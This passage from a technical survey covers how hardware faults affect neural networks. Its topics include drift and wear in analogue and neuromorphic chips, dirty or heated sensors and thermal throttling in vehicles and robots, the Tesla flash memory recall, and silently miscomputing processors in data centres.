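### Noise, temperature and limited rewriting

*Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) describes three errors in phase-change weights: drift, programming noise and read noise. Programming noise is the difference between the target conductance and the conductance actually written. Read noise varies from one reading to the next, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

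Read noise varies between devices. In *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), researchers recorded the current through 16,384 phase-change devices, sampling each 4,096 times. In some devices, the conductance jumped between distinct levels. The researchers had programmed the array days earlier so that drift would be too slow to disturb the measurement.

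Conductance also changes with temperature, so an analogue chip can give different answers when it is cold and when it is hot. Joshi and colleagues call this a critical issue for any analogue hardware and suggest recalibrating the normalisation for temperature too. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes newer phase-change devices that drift much less, though the response of 27 of them to ambient temperature still had to be measured. According to the same paper, analogue memories typically compute with an effective precision of only 3 to 4 bits, but these devices did better.

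Rewriting also wears out the devices. Kundu and colleagues give typical limits of about 10^5 write cycles for Flash memory, 10^7 for phase-change memory and 10^10 for oxide-based resistive memory. The limit can vary within one array, because devices close to the voltage source receive more current and get hotter during writing. In a simulated phase-change array of 128 by 128 cells, the limit ranged from 10^6 cycles in one corner to 10^10 in the opposite corner.

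### Larger networks and newer devices

Phase-change chips have since run much larger networks. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran their main test on a speech network with more than 45 million weights. They spread it over more than 140 million devices on five chips and reached 98.1% of the software version's accuracy. In *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model*, Mackin and Rasch put a language model with 7.1 million weights on a single chip, and its average accuracy on seven tasks was 1.8% below the software version's. These results show that programming errors and read noise are manageable at this scale, but they do not measure ageing.

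*CiMBA* (2025) addresses ageing in its design for an analogue chip that would turn the electrical signals of a portable DNA sequencer into a sequence of DNA letters. The researchers programmed weights into a physical phase-change array and measured their drift over one day to check the simulator used for the design. A standard network for the task lost more than 7% in accuracy. Computing the first layer digitally reduced the loss to 4.17%. A redesigned network with wider layers lost 1.96%, but it needed 1.7 million weights instead of 0.47 million.

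Resistive memory drifts differently. *VeRA+* (2026) models this drift, based on measurements of real devices, as a random shift in each conductance. The shift is upwards on average, and both its average and its spread grow with the logarithm of time. In simulations of drift from one second to ten years, ResNets lost more than 80% of their accuracy on an image classification test with 100 categories, while the language model BERT lost little.

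Drift also depends on the material. In *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), a resistive chip's conductance shifted by about the same amount after programming whatever value it had stored, so small conductances changed proportionally more. The devices in *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2025) drifted by less than 3%, compared with up to 30% over the same period in a widely used model of resistive memory. But that model is based on thousands of devices, and the researchers give it more statistical weight than their own measurements.

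Large language models are harder to run on this hardware. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog Foundation Models* that unmodified models perform worse on it than on digital chips, even when the digital chips use only 4-bit numbers. According to Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, the query, key and value weights are the most sensitive. These weights determine which other words the model takes into account and what it uses from them.

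When a language model writes text from left to right, a wrong word caused by a drifted weight stays in the input for later words. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) therefore proposes running diffusion language models on analogue chips, because these models refine their text over several passes.

### Wear in brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the time between spikes carries information. Several designs store the connections between neurons in phase-change or resistive memory, which needs higher voltages or currents than ordinary circuits. These wear out the transistors around the memory faster.

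In *Dynamic Reliability Management in Neuromorphic Computing*, Song, Hanamshet and colleagues (2021) simulated a neuromorphic chip with phase-change memory that needs about 3 volts to read. They set the simulation so that two years of continuous use would raise the threshold voltage by 10%, which engineers commonly treat as the limit before timing errors appear.

Some of this wear reverses when the voltage drops, so a chip can partly recover by resting its circuits. But a resting neuron cannot send spikes, and the delay changes the timing the network depends on. Song and colleagues estimated the wear of each block from the number of spikes its neurons had sent, and rested the block when the estimate passed a limit. Across ten applications, resting reduced the threshold shift after two years from 10% to 4.8%, but lowered accuracy by 4.52% on average. The accuracy of the image classifier VGG16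 fell from 91.62% to 90.1%, while that of a heart-rate estimator fell from 99.1% to 90.0%.

The operator therefore gives up accuracy immediately to avoid errors that might appear years later. That makes sense for an implant that is hard to replace, but for a cheap sensor it may be better to accept the wear and replace the chip. Using 32 blocks instead of 12 also reduced wear by 51%, because each block did less work.

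Another option is to place the busiest parts of a network where they cause the least wear. Estimates of the benefit differ widely, even between papers that share authors. Kundu and colleagues report a 38% reduction in wear from a placement program called RENEU, while Song and colleagues found a 2.5% reduction with the same program.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy for ageing in digital chips is to run the clock slightly slower. Sarmadi and colleagues also tried three ways of training the digit network to tolerate ageing. In the first, they measured how ageing changed each layer's outputs and added random noise of a similar size to those outputs during training. This network did better than the original at every ageing level, and its accuracy was about 52% higher at 0.8 volts and level 45.

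In the second, they added noise to the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. At 0.8 volts, the noise improved accuracy beyond level 30 but lowered it on a new or lightly worn chip. At 0.6 volts, it raised accuracy by up to 25% at level 20.

Adding both kinds of noise together failed at both voltages, possibly because training can tolerate only a limited amount of noise. In the phase-change study, noise above about 8% of a layer's largest weight stopped the network from reaching its normal accuracy.

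The best of the three methods, training with noise on the layer outputs, recovered the network's accuracy up to almost level 50 at 0.8 volts when the clock period was 1.1% longer. The original network lasted almost to the end of the chip's life with a period 2.7% longer, so the extra 1.6 percentage points of clock period did more than the training.

Training with noise matters more in analogue chips, because a slower clock cannot restore a weight that has changed. Joshi and colleagues retrained their networks with random noise on the weights, at 3.8% of each layer's largest weight. With the programming errors of real devices included, these networks were about 6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than networks trained the ordinary way. The noise level did not have to be exact, so one trained network could be used on many chips. Noise training made little difference on the easy digit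 task with the low-drift resistive devices.

Noise training prepares a network for errors of a certain size, whereas recalibration corrects for drift as it happens. *Hybrid In-memory Computing Architecture for the Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a simulation in which a network was trained on phase-change devices while they drifted. The network then kept its accuracy for about a million seconds, or 12 days, without correction. Its accuracy later fell as low as 9.37%, and recalibrating the normalisation brought it back close to the original. Recalibration needs stored example images and idle time, which a chip in a hospital monitor may not have.

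Rewriting the weights removes the accumulated differences between devices, but it also restarts drift at its fastest phase. With ν = 0.05, a freshly written device loses 23% of its conductance in the first hour, while one that is 30 days old loses about 3% over the next 30 days. A chip that rewrites its weights therefore still needs the scale factor. Wear also limits how often a chip can rewrite its weights. Rewriting every hour for ten years takes about 88,000 cycles, which would nearly wear out Flash memory. Phase-change memory would be unharmed at one pulse per rewrite, but accurate programming takes several pulses, and at ten per rewrite the total would be close to the 10^6 cycles that the weakest cells in the simulated array can endure.

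Broken devices need a different remedy because neither scaling nor rewriting can repair them. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 10% of the devices in a control network failed. Retraining the network around the failures cut its error from about 0.34 to 0.086. However, every chip has different broken devices, so each would need its own training run.

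To avoid retraining all the weights, some designers leave the analogue weights as they are and add a small digital part that learns the correction. *VeRA+* uses this method against drift in resistive memory. Li (2026) uses it to adapt language models to analogue chips and to new tasks, and reports a 4% overhead per layer compared with a fully analogue design.

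## Cameras, heat and worn memory in vehicles and robots, 2017 to 2026

The hardware errors described so far corrupt a network's weights or its arithmetic. A car or robot can also fail when both are correct. Its sensors are exposed to the weather, and a dirty lens gives the network a worse picture. Its computer is often a small chip in a sealed box without a fan, and when the chip gets hot it may produce its answer too late.

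### Worse inputs from dirty and worn sensors

*SoildNet* (2019), a paper on detecting dirt on car cameras, lists mud, grass, oil, dust, sand, snow, raindrops and fog among the things that can cover a lens. Mud hides part of the scene from the network. It is also so close to the lens that it appears as a wide, blurred dark smudge, which a detector may mistake for an object. A water drop lets light through but bends it. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) shows how one large drop disturbs both object detection and segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Scratches scatter light, so at night a headlight's glare can spread and hide a pedestrian next to it.

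Heat can shift a camera's focus. If an aluminium mount holding a lens 10 millimetres from the image sensor warms by 60 °C, it grows by about 14 micrometres. With an f/2 lens, a point of light then becomes a disc 7 micrometres wide, or just over two 3-micrometre pixels. With a focal length of 6 millimetres, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 20 metres but only 10 at 100 metres, so the blur mostly affects distant objects. Lens makers can reduce the shift by combining materials whose expansions partly cancel.

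Heat also adds noise, because the current that leaks into a pixel in darkness roughly doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. At night, this noise can hide the faint edges that a detector needs to find someone in dark clothes.

Some pixels fail permanently after manufacture. *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024) describes these defects, which usually affect a single pixel and accumulate over the years. Forensic experts can estimate a picture's age from them. A median filter removes most of them by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 block. If a stuck pixel has a value of 255 and its eight neighbours are about 50, the filter returns about 50. It also erases real details one pixel wide, such as a distant tail light.

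Vibration can turn a camera slightly in its mount. Software can estimate an object's distance from a single camera by measuring the angle between the horizon and the point where the object touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 50 metres ahead is 1.72° below the horizon. If the camera tilts by 0.2° and the software does not correct for it, the estimate becomes 45 or 57 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The detector still finds the object and labels it correctly, but the car brakes too early or too late.

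Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar does so with radio waves, and both need a strong enough echo. If dirt on a lidar's window lets 70% of the light through, 49% of the echo remains, because the light crosses the window twice. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so a range of 200 metres shrinks to 140. If wet snow weakened a radar signal by the same amount, the range would fall only to about 167 metres, because the echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of the distance. In both cases the network receives fewer points from distant objects and detects them later. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), it is unclear whether a lidar or a camera can interpret data altered by contamination on its own surface.

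### Simulated and real corruption

Researchers have mostly tested networks on artificially damaged pictures. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. That year, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues damaged everyday photographs and street scenes in the same way, and standard object detectors kept as little as 30–60% of their original performance.

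The main reason to simulate dirt is that nobody can photograph the same moment of real traffic through a clean lens and through the same lens covered in mud. According to the 2021 survey, the car supplier Valeo therefore trained a network to add artificial dirt to clean pictures. The results look very close to real dirt, but this is weak evidence about a network's accuracy, because pictures that look alike to people may cause different errors.

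Simulation probably works best for damage that affects the whole picture evenly and follows simple physics, such as defocus. It is less reliable for dirt and dead pixels. Artificial noise usually changes from frame to frame, so software that combines several frames can average it out, whereas real mud hides the same part of the view in every frame. Tests also usually add the damage to the finished picture. In a real camera, the steps that reconstruct colour, sharpen edges and adjust brightness can spread a bad pixel's error to its neighbours.

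Age may also leave traces that simulations omit. *Device (In)Dependence* reports that an AlexNet image classifier sorted pictures into five age groups with more than 85% accuracy, and suggests that the network used other traces of age besides strong pixel defects.

### Chips that slow themselves down

Most processors lower their clock speed when they get too hot, which engineers call thermal throttling. This protects the chip, and the network produces the same outputs more slowly.

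Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni (2020), in *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference*, ran five image classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. In one test without a fan, the chip reached its limit of 80 °C after about 50 seconds, and classification speed then fell from about 16 images a second to about 10 over the next 15 minutes. A fan prevented throttling in all indoor tests and made some combinations of model and software up to 90% faster, but raised the computer's power use by at least 10% while the fan was on. In outdoor tests without a fan, at air temperatures between 22 and 36 °C, speed varied by up to 27.7%.

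Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, found a cheaper remedy for the newer Raspberry Pi 5, which is to lower its maximum clock speed. Without a fan, it throttled 1,823 times in half an hour and processed 12.3 frames a second, against 14.5 with one. When they lowered the cap from 2.4 to 1.8 gigahertz, the chip never throttled, ran only 1.4% slower than before and used 12% less power. The room was at about 23 °C. Their first tests suggest that lowering the clock speed no longer prevents throttling once the air reaches 27 °C, and a car parked in the sun gets much hotter than that.

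Throttling depends heavily on the chip and its cooling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model that describes pictures in words throttled after 14 to 17 minutes and became about 24% slower. When a separate accelerator chip did the work, the Pi stayed below 56 °C and kept its speed. A Jetson, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots, stayed at or below 65 °C. Ahmadi and co-authors found that warmer surroundings raised the power use of an older Jetson, the TX2, by about 20% on average but lengthened the running time by at most 5%.

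### How a hot chip falls behind

A simple formula explains why a few degrees can matter so much. A chip that uses P watts in air at temperature T_air heads towards a final temperature of

T_final = T_air + R × P

where R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which each watt warms the chip. The gap between the current and the final temperature shrinks exponentially:

T(t) = T_final + (T_start − T_final) × exp(−t/τ)

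Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, used this model to simulate a robot's computer in a sealed box in the desert. They assumed R is 2 °C per watt, τ is 30 seconds, and the chip uses 5 watts when idle and 25 watts when running its largest detector. The simulated chip throttles to 15 watts at 90 °C and returns to full speed once it cools to 85 °C.

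In air at 45 °C, the idle chip is at 55 °C. The busy chip would settle at 95 °C, so it reaches its 90 °C limit after about 62 seconds. The throttled chip would settle at 75 °C and takes about 12 seconds to cool to 85 °C. In air at 55 °C, the busy chip reaches its limit after only 29 seconds. Once throttled, it approaches 85 °C but never reaches it, so it stays slow for the rest of the two-minute run.

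The simulation matches this calculation. With the largest detector running all the time, the robot went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection at 45 °C, and up to 91 seconds at 55 °C. At 6 kilometres an hour, it would cover about 21 metres in the first case and 150 in the second.

These results come from a badly cooled chip running a heavy workload with a strict deadline. The largest detector missed that deadline about half the time even when the chip was cool. Roy and colleagues checked the heating formula on a laptop and found that it matched the measurements to within 1 °C, but the laptop's fan kept the machine from throttling. They also cite a test in which a larger Jetson, in an outdoor box at 40 °C, throttled under an artificial stress load but not when running an ordinary detector.

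### Why a late detection counts as a miss

If a detector starts on the newest camera image as soon as it finishes the last one, each result is one processing time old when it appears and two processing times old just before the next result replaces it. The car therefore acts on information up to 125 milliseconds old at 16 images a second, and up to 200 milliseconds old at 10 images a second. The table shows how far a vehicle travels in that time.

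| Speed | At 16 images a second | At 10 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (delivery robot) | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 50 km/h (city street) | 1.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 130 km/h (motorway) | 4.5 m | 7.2 m |

If the software waits for three detections in a row before it brakes, the delay can grow to four processing times. During that delay, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels up to 3.5 metres at the faster rate and 5.6 metres at the slower one.

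A late result can also be in the wrong place. Standard tests count a detection as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box around an object and the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together, or more in stricter tests. If a box of width w is off by a distance d to one side, that share is (w − d)/(w + d), which falls below one half once d exceeds a third of w. A pedestrian half a metre wide who crosses the road at 1.5 metres a second moves a third of their width in 0.11 seconds.

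At 16 images a second, the latest result is therefore good enough about 78% of the time. At 10 images a second, it is good enough 11% of the time, even though the network draws every box correctly for the image it is given.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) tested this effect in *Towards Streaming Perception* by comparing a detector's latest output with the scene at every moment of a street video. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, on a scale up to 100. The score fell from 38.0 in the ordinary test to 6.2 when delay counted. It recovered to 17.8 with better scheduling, tracking and a forecast of where each object would be. Simulating unlimited computing power raised it only to 20.3, so faster chips alone would not solve the problem.

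A system can fall behind unevenly, skipping some frames. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives the example of a detector that finishes the first frame in time for the third and never processes the second. Some detectors avoid the lag by predicting the next frame's boxes. According to *DaDe* (2022), such a system can collapse when it cannot keep up, because it always predicts exactly one frame ahead.

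Processing time can also depend on the scene. In *Lotus*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two-stage detectors, which first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one. More proposals take longer, so a crowded street can slow the system. They trained a controller to set the clock speeds twice per image, which reduced the variation in processing time by up to 72.8%.

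### Worn flash memory in Tesla cars

The clearest documented case of wear in a car's computer involved flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. Writing or erasing a flash cell drives electrons through a thin insulating layer, and each cycle damages the layer a little. When a block of cells wears out, the memory's controller replaces it with a spare, until no spares are left.

Tesla's 2012 to 2018 Model S and 2016 to 2018 Model X cars had an 8-gigabyte flash chip in the computer behind the centre screen. The US car safety regulator, NHTSA (2021), put the chip's rated life at about 3,000 write cycles in a letter asking Tesla for a recall. At 1.4 cycles a day per block, the chip would last 3,000/1.4 = 2,143 days, or just under six years, while the average car on US roads was about 12 years old.

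By July 2020, 14.2–17.3% of the computers in the 2012 to 2015 cars had failed, compared with 1.9–4.1% in the newer ones. Tesla confirmed to the regulator that all the computers would eventually fail, and expected replacements to peak in early 2022.

When the memory wore out, the centre screen went black. Drivers lost the rear-view camera image and the windscreen defrosting controls. They could also lose turn signal sounds and alerts from Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The letter attributes the effect on Autopilot to these missing alerts and to lost driver sensing. It does not report wrong outputs from Autopilot's neural networks.

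Tesla (2021) replied that this was not a defect. It argued that the law does not require parts that never wear out, that 3,000 cycles was an industry standard, and that drivers could still operate the car safely. The regulator thought a part that provides safety functions should last much longer than five or six years. Tesla nevertheless agreed to a recall.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) covers 134,951 cars. Tesla replaced the memory chip for free with a 64-gigabyte one. If the car writes the same amount of data and the new cells have the same rating, each cell wears one-eighth as fast and the memory would last about 47 years. Software updates also kept the rear-view image working after the memory failed and warned most drivers one to six months before the failure.

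NHTSA closed the case in May 2024. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) reports 15,949 incidents and no crashes or injuries, and concludes that the recall appears to address the risk.

Two later recalls also involved loss of the rear-view image, but not because of wear. According to NHTSA (2022), the screen's processor in 129,960 newer Teslas could overheat during fast charging or while preparing for it, then lag or restart. Drivers could lose the rear-view image, the gear display and warning lights. NHTSA (2025) describes a recall of 239,382 cars in which a short circuit in the car's computer could cut off the rear-view image.

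### Checking, cleaning and slowing down

A car can respond to a dirty lens only if it detects the dirt. General tests for data drift may raise an alarm, but the car also needs to locate the dirt. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is soiled, so the software can keep using the clean parts. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) estimates the type and severity of the damage and the risk to the driving software before that software visibly fails. These checks are usually neural networks themselves, so they can miss kinds of dirt that were rare in their training data.

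Dirt is the only sensor damage that a car can reverse by itself. *SoildNet* describes a system that sprays warm water on the lens when it detects soiling. The water comes from a separate tank that the owner has to refill, and washing cannot repair a scratch.

Software can correct for a tilted camera while the car drives. On a straight, level road, the lane markings appear to meet at a point on the horizon. With the camera in the focus example, a tilt of 0.2° moves this point by about 7 pixels, which is easy to measure by averaging over many frames. The method needs visible markings, and it fails if hills or a heavy load in the boot tilt the car and the software treats this as a loose camera.

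Different types of sensor can compensate for each other's failures, but only if they fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of objects and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same object in 0.25% of cases. If snow or slush also blinds both sensors at once 1% of the time, the share of objects both miss rises to about 1.25%, five times as high.

When these measures are not enough, the system has to do less. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a simple rule that switches off all the vision software if there is any dirt on the lens, and a milder one that lowers the confidence of the software's outputs. For other failures, Studer and colleagues suggest a fallback such as an earlier version of the model or a system of fixed rules.

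A hot computer can switch to a smaller network. Roy and colleagues forecast the chip's temperature five seconds ahead and ruled out any detector that would bring it close to the limit. In the simulation at 45 °C, this avoided throttling entirely and reduced missed deadlines from 44.3% to 39.6%, compared with a method that reacted only to slow results, but agreement with the largest detector's output fell from 97.5% to 95.0%. With a 25% longer deadline, the simpler method missed at most 1% of deadlines and was more accurate overall, so the forecast was worthwhile only with the shorter deadline.

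A vehicle can also drive more slowly. If its detector drops from 16 to 10 images a second, slowing from 50 to 31 kilometres an hour keeps the distance travelled per image the same. The shorter braking distance adds some safety, but a sudden slowdown on a motorway is dangerous.

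## Processors that miscompute in silence, 2018 to 2026

A processor that calculates wrongly may give no sign of it. This makes the fault harder for a car's software to detect than a dirty lens, which changes the picture, or an overheated chip, which slows down. Around 2016, engineers at Google and at Meta, the owner of Facebook, began to find servers in their data centres that silently corrupted data. Software engineers had usually assumed that a faulty processor would crash or freeze.

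In a 2025 engineering article, Meta dates its first findings of silent errors to 2016 and its large-scale search for faulty chips to 2018. Meta and Google both published accounts in 2021. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) traced errors to individual cores, the units of a processor that each run programs independently, and called the faulty ones mercurial. The errors were fleeting, and a small change to a program could make them far more or less frequent.

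### Missing files and false alarms

In 2021, Meta described an incident that began with files missing from a database. A program calculated each file's size before unpacking it and skipped any file of size zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes gave zero for files that were not empty. Engineers traced the error to a single core, which returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53 but gave the correct result for 1.1^52.

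*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes similar cases at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. One storage program kept reporting that customers' data did not match its checksum, a short number calculated from the data to reveal later changes. After weeks of work, engineers found that the data was fine and that one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksum. Another faulty processor made a service report 26 false errors in about four and a half hours.

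A third Alibaba processor calculated correctly but mixed up old and new data. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in a small memory called a cache, and this processor sometimes failed to keep the copies consistent. As a result, when one part of a program wrote data and their checksum, another part sometimes read a mixture of old and new.

In these cases a checksum mismatch at least revealed the fault. There is no mismatch if the core makes its error before it calculates the checksum. For example, if a core adds 7 and 1, gets 0 and then calculates the checksum of 0, the checksum matches the wrong result.

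### How many chips are faulty

Alibaba has published the most exact count of processors with silent errors. Over 32 months, Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres, using 633 test programs from the manufacturer. They found silent errors in 361 processors per million. Every processor design in the fleet had faulty chips, at rates from 8 to 929 per million.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate from Google, that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. About 5,000 defective chips per million get past the factory's tests, including those whose defects only cause crashes or other visible errors, while the industry expects 100 to 500. Manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million for commercial chips and close to zero for chips used in cars,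 according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers.

| Source | What it counts | Chips per million |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Processors with silent errors in Alibaba's tests | 361 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Chips with silent errors at Google | about 1,000 |
| Mitra and colleagues | All defective chips that passed factory tests | about 5,000 |
| Computer Architecture Today | Makers' target for commercial chips | 100 |

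The two silent-error rates come from different tests, and both are probably too low because tests can miss faulty chips. Even Alibaba's rate implies an average of 3.6 faulty processors in a cluster of 10,000, and only about a 3% chance that there are none.

Meta also gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particles. The comparison needs care, because a particle causes a single transient error while a defective chip keeps making errors.

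Mitra and colleagues measured how often faulty processors return wrong results. Under test, the median faulty processor returned 820,000 wrong results per billion hours, or one every 51 days. Among faulty machine-learning accelerators running training jobs, the median was 916,000 per billion hours, or one every 45 days, which is close to the rate estimated for a healthy TPU in orbit.

If one chip in a thousand errs at the median rate, the average over the whole fleet is only 820 errors per billion chip-hours. But all of these errors come from a few machines, so an operator who can identify those machines can remove the source, which isn't possible for errors caused by cosmic rays.

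### Small errors in the wrong numbers

In the fault injection studies described earlier, flips of the top exponent bit did the most damage. Wang and colleagues rarely saw such flips in processors that were actually faulty. Most of the wrong bits in floating-point results were in the mantissa, so these results were usually only slightly off. Of the wrong 64-bit results, 99.9% were off by less than 0.02%, and about 80% of the wrong 32-bit ones were off by less than 5%. Integers have no exponent to preserve their scale, and 40% of the wrong 32-bit integers were off by more than 100%.

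A neural network would probably tolerate many of these small floating-point errors, but they are the hardest to catch because a check for values outside the normal range would miss them. The result may not apply to accelerators that use short formats. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, so flipping even the lowest one changes a number by 0.4% to 0.8%.

### Why factory tests miss these chips

A factory has only a few minutes to test each chip, so it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An operation on two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, and a machine that tried a trillion pairs a second would need about 10^19 years to test them all.

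Testing is also difficult because a chip can fail at one permitted combination of voltage, clock frequency and temperature and work at every other. Five values of each make 125 combinations, which would take more than ten hours to test at five minutes each.

Heat explained several puzzling processor errors at Alibaba. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, a temperature within its normal range. Days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another had a core that miscalculated only when the other cores were busy. The other cores did not share the faulty part, but they shared a cooling system with the bad core, and their work warmed it. On a third processor, test Y failed only if test X had run first and heated the chip. Another processor seemed to improve after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and produced less heat.

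Wang and colleagues found that the error rate grew exponentially with temperature in six of the 27 faulty processors they studied closely. Errors that appeared only at high temperatures tended to be rare even then, which makes them doubly hard to find.

Whether a defective core makes an error can also depend on the instructions it has just executed. Vavelidou and colleagues took instructions that had failed on 14 defective Google servers and ran them alone in a loop for 100 hours on every core, using the inputs that had failed. Only one server repeated the error. A second did so when they ran the short block of code around the instruction. Neither method reproduced the error on the other twelve, so a test that checks each instruction separately would probably have passed them.

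### Defects from the start, or wear

Some chips fail only after months in service. Meta describes these failures as wear and recommends testing devices throughout their lives. Google's engineers mostly attribute them to early-life failure, in which a manufacturing defect is harmless at first and gets worse with use. They argue that the errors appear much sooner than a chip's expected end of life.

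The distinction between manufacturing defects and wear is not sharp, because a defect can speed up the same physical process that wears out a sound wire. If a flaw leaves a wire with half its proper cross-section, the current density there doubles, so by Black's formula the wire lasts only a quarter as long.

Alibaba's data seem to suggest that most defects were present from the start. About 90% of its faulty processors failed a test before entering production, and only 0.348 per 10,000 processors failed the regular tests afterwards. However, most of the failures before production came not in the delivery tests but in a later test, run after the system was reinstalled. Alibaba began the programme in 2021 with a fleet that included processors from 2017, so some of these machines may already have been in use for years.

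On one widely used type of server, Google caught only 12% of the defective machines in a few days of testing before deployment and found the other 88% in service. The faults found in service did not necessarily develop there, since the early tests may have missed them.

Returned chips give more direct evidence. Google sent fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis. Of these, 29% failed factory tests that they had once passed, so they had degraded since. Another 28% had defects that the factory's tests could not detect when the chips were made. The manufacturers found nothing wrong with 36%, and the remaining 7% were damaged in transit. About half of the chips with a diagnosed defect had therefore degraded after leaving the factory. Google chose the chips that seemed most worth analysing, so the share in the whole fleet could differ.

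The 14 servers that Vavelidou and colleagues studied were between 6 and 81 months old, with a median of just under two years. The researchers take this spread as evidence that ageing is not the only cause. The evidence is fairly weak, because a server's age at the time of the study does not show when its fault began. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), in which the Chinese company ByteDance studied 23 defective graphics processors, concludes that silent errors in these chips often arise through ageing.

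Manufacturing defects probably account for most of the faulty processors, and some of those defects cause errors only after a period of use. None of these studies shows failures rising steadily with age, as they would if ordinary wear were the main cause.

### Intel's desktop processors

Too much voltage can also speed up ordinary wear enough to damage healthy chips within a year or two. In 2024, owners of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors reported frequent crashes, many of them in games. Intel found that the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, had been requesting too much voltage.

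In September 2024, Intel traced the damage to the circuit that distributes the clock signal within a core. High voltage and heat had aged this circuit and distorted the timing of the signal. The minimum voltage at which the chip ran reliably then rose until the normal supply was no longer enough. This is the loss of margin described in the section on chip wear, but it happened years earlier than expected.

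Intel extended the warranty by two years and issued microcode updates that limited the voltage. The updates could prevent further damage but not repair a worn chip. Intel also acknowledged that some early 13th-generation chips had a manufacturing fault, oxidation in the connections between wiring layers, but linked only a small number of the crashes to it.

Owners of the Intel processors noticed the problem because their computers crashed. Games often crashed while unpacking compressed data, where one wrong result can make everything after it unreadable. A program that did not detect the error might have continued with the wrong value. The Intel case is good evidence that wear can make a recent processor unreliable, but it does not show how often worn chips produce wrong results without anyone noticing.

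### Meta's three detectors

Fleetscanner, one of three methods Meta uses to search its fleet for faulty processors, runs when a server is already out of service, for example for a repair or a firmware upgrade. It runs short programs aimed at particular kinds of defect and flags machines that give unexpected results. Each server is tested about every 45 to 60 days. A fault that appears at a random time between tests therefore goes unnoticed for three to four weeks on average, even if the next test is certain to catch it. A server under repair may also be cooler than one in use, so the test may miss faults that appear only at higher temperatures.

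Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside the server's normal work, and it covers the whole fleet within days. If a fault causes one error a minute on average, a one-second test has less than a 2% chance of catching it, but 300 such tests have a 99% chance. Repeating short tests does not help with a fault that shows only after minutes of sustained load.

Tests that run alongside live workloads must not slow them down, and they can leave behind settings that affect those workloads (Meta, 2022). According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, in-service tests found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. The rest required out-of-service tests, which at that time reached each machine only about every six months.

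Hardware Sentinel analyses the crashes and other errors that ordinary programs produce, rather than running tests, and looks for cores where these errors cluster. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

Google uses a similar rule, which Mitra and colleagues describe. It flags a core if, within 30 days, the machine's operating system has crashed at least five times, at least 80% of the crashes were on that core, and they occurred in at least three different functions. A software bug would usually crash the same function on many cores, while a hardware defect tends to crash different functions on one core. If five crashes fell at random on a processor with 64 cores, the chance that four or more hit the same core would be about 1 in 53,000. More than 70% of the cores flagged this way silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

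These methods can find a silent fault only if the chip also sometimes fails visibly. A defect that affects only floating-point results may never cause a crash, because programs rarely use those results as memory addresses. Vavelidou and colleagues found that 93% of the errors they recorded came from floating-point and vector instructions, which neural networks use heavily. Crash analysis is therefore probably least effective at finding faults in the arithmetic that matters most to a network.

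### Fewer tests or more varied ones

Testing takes computing time away from paying customers, so operators want tests that find the most faults per hour. Alibaba ran its full set of 633 test programs every three months, and each run took 10.55 hours. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the programs found no faults.

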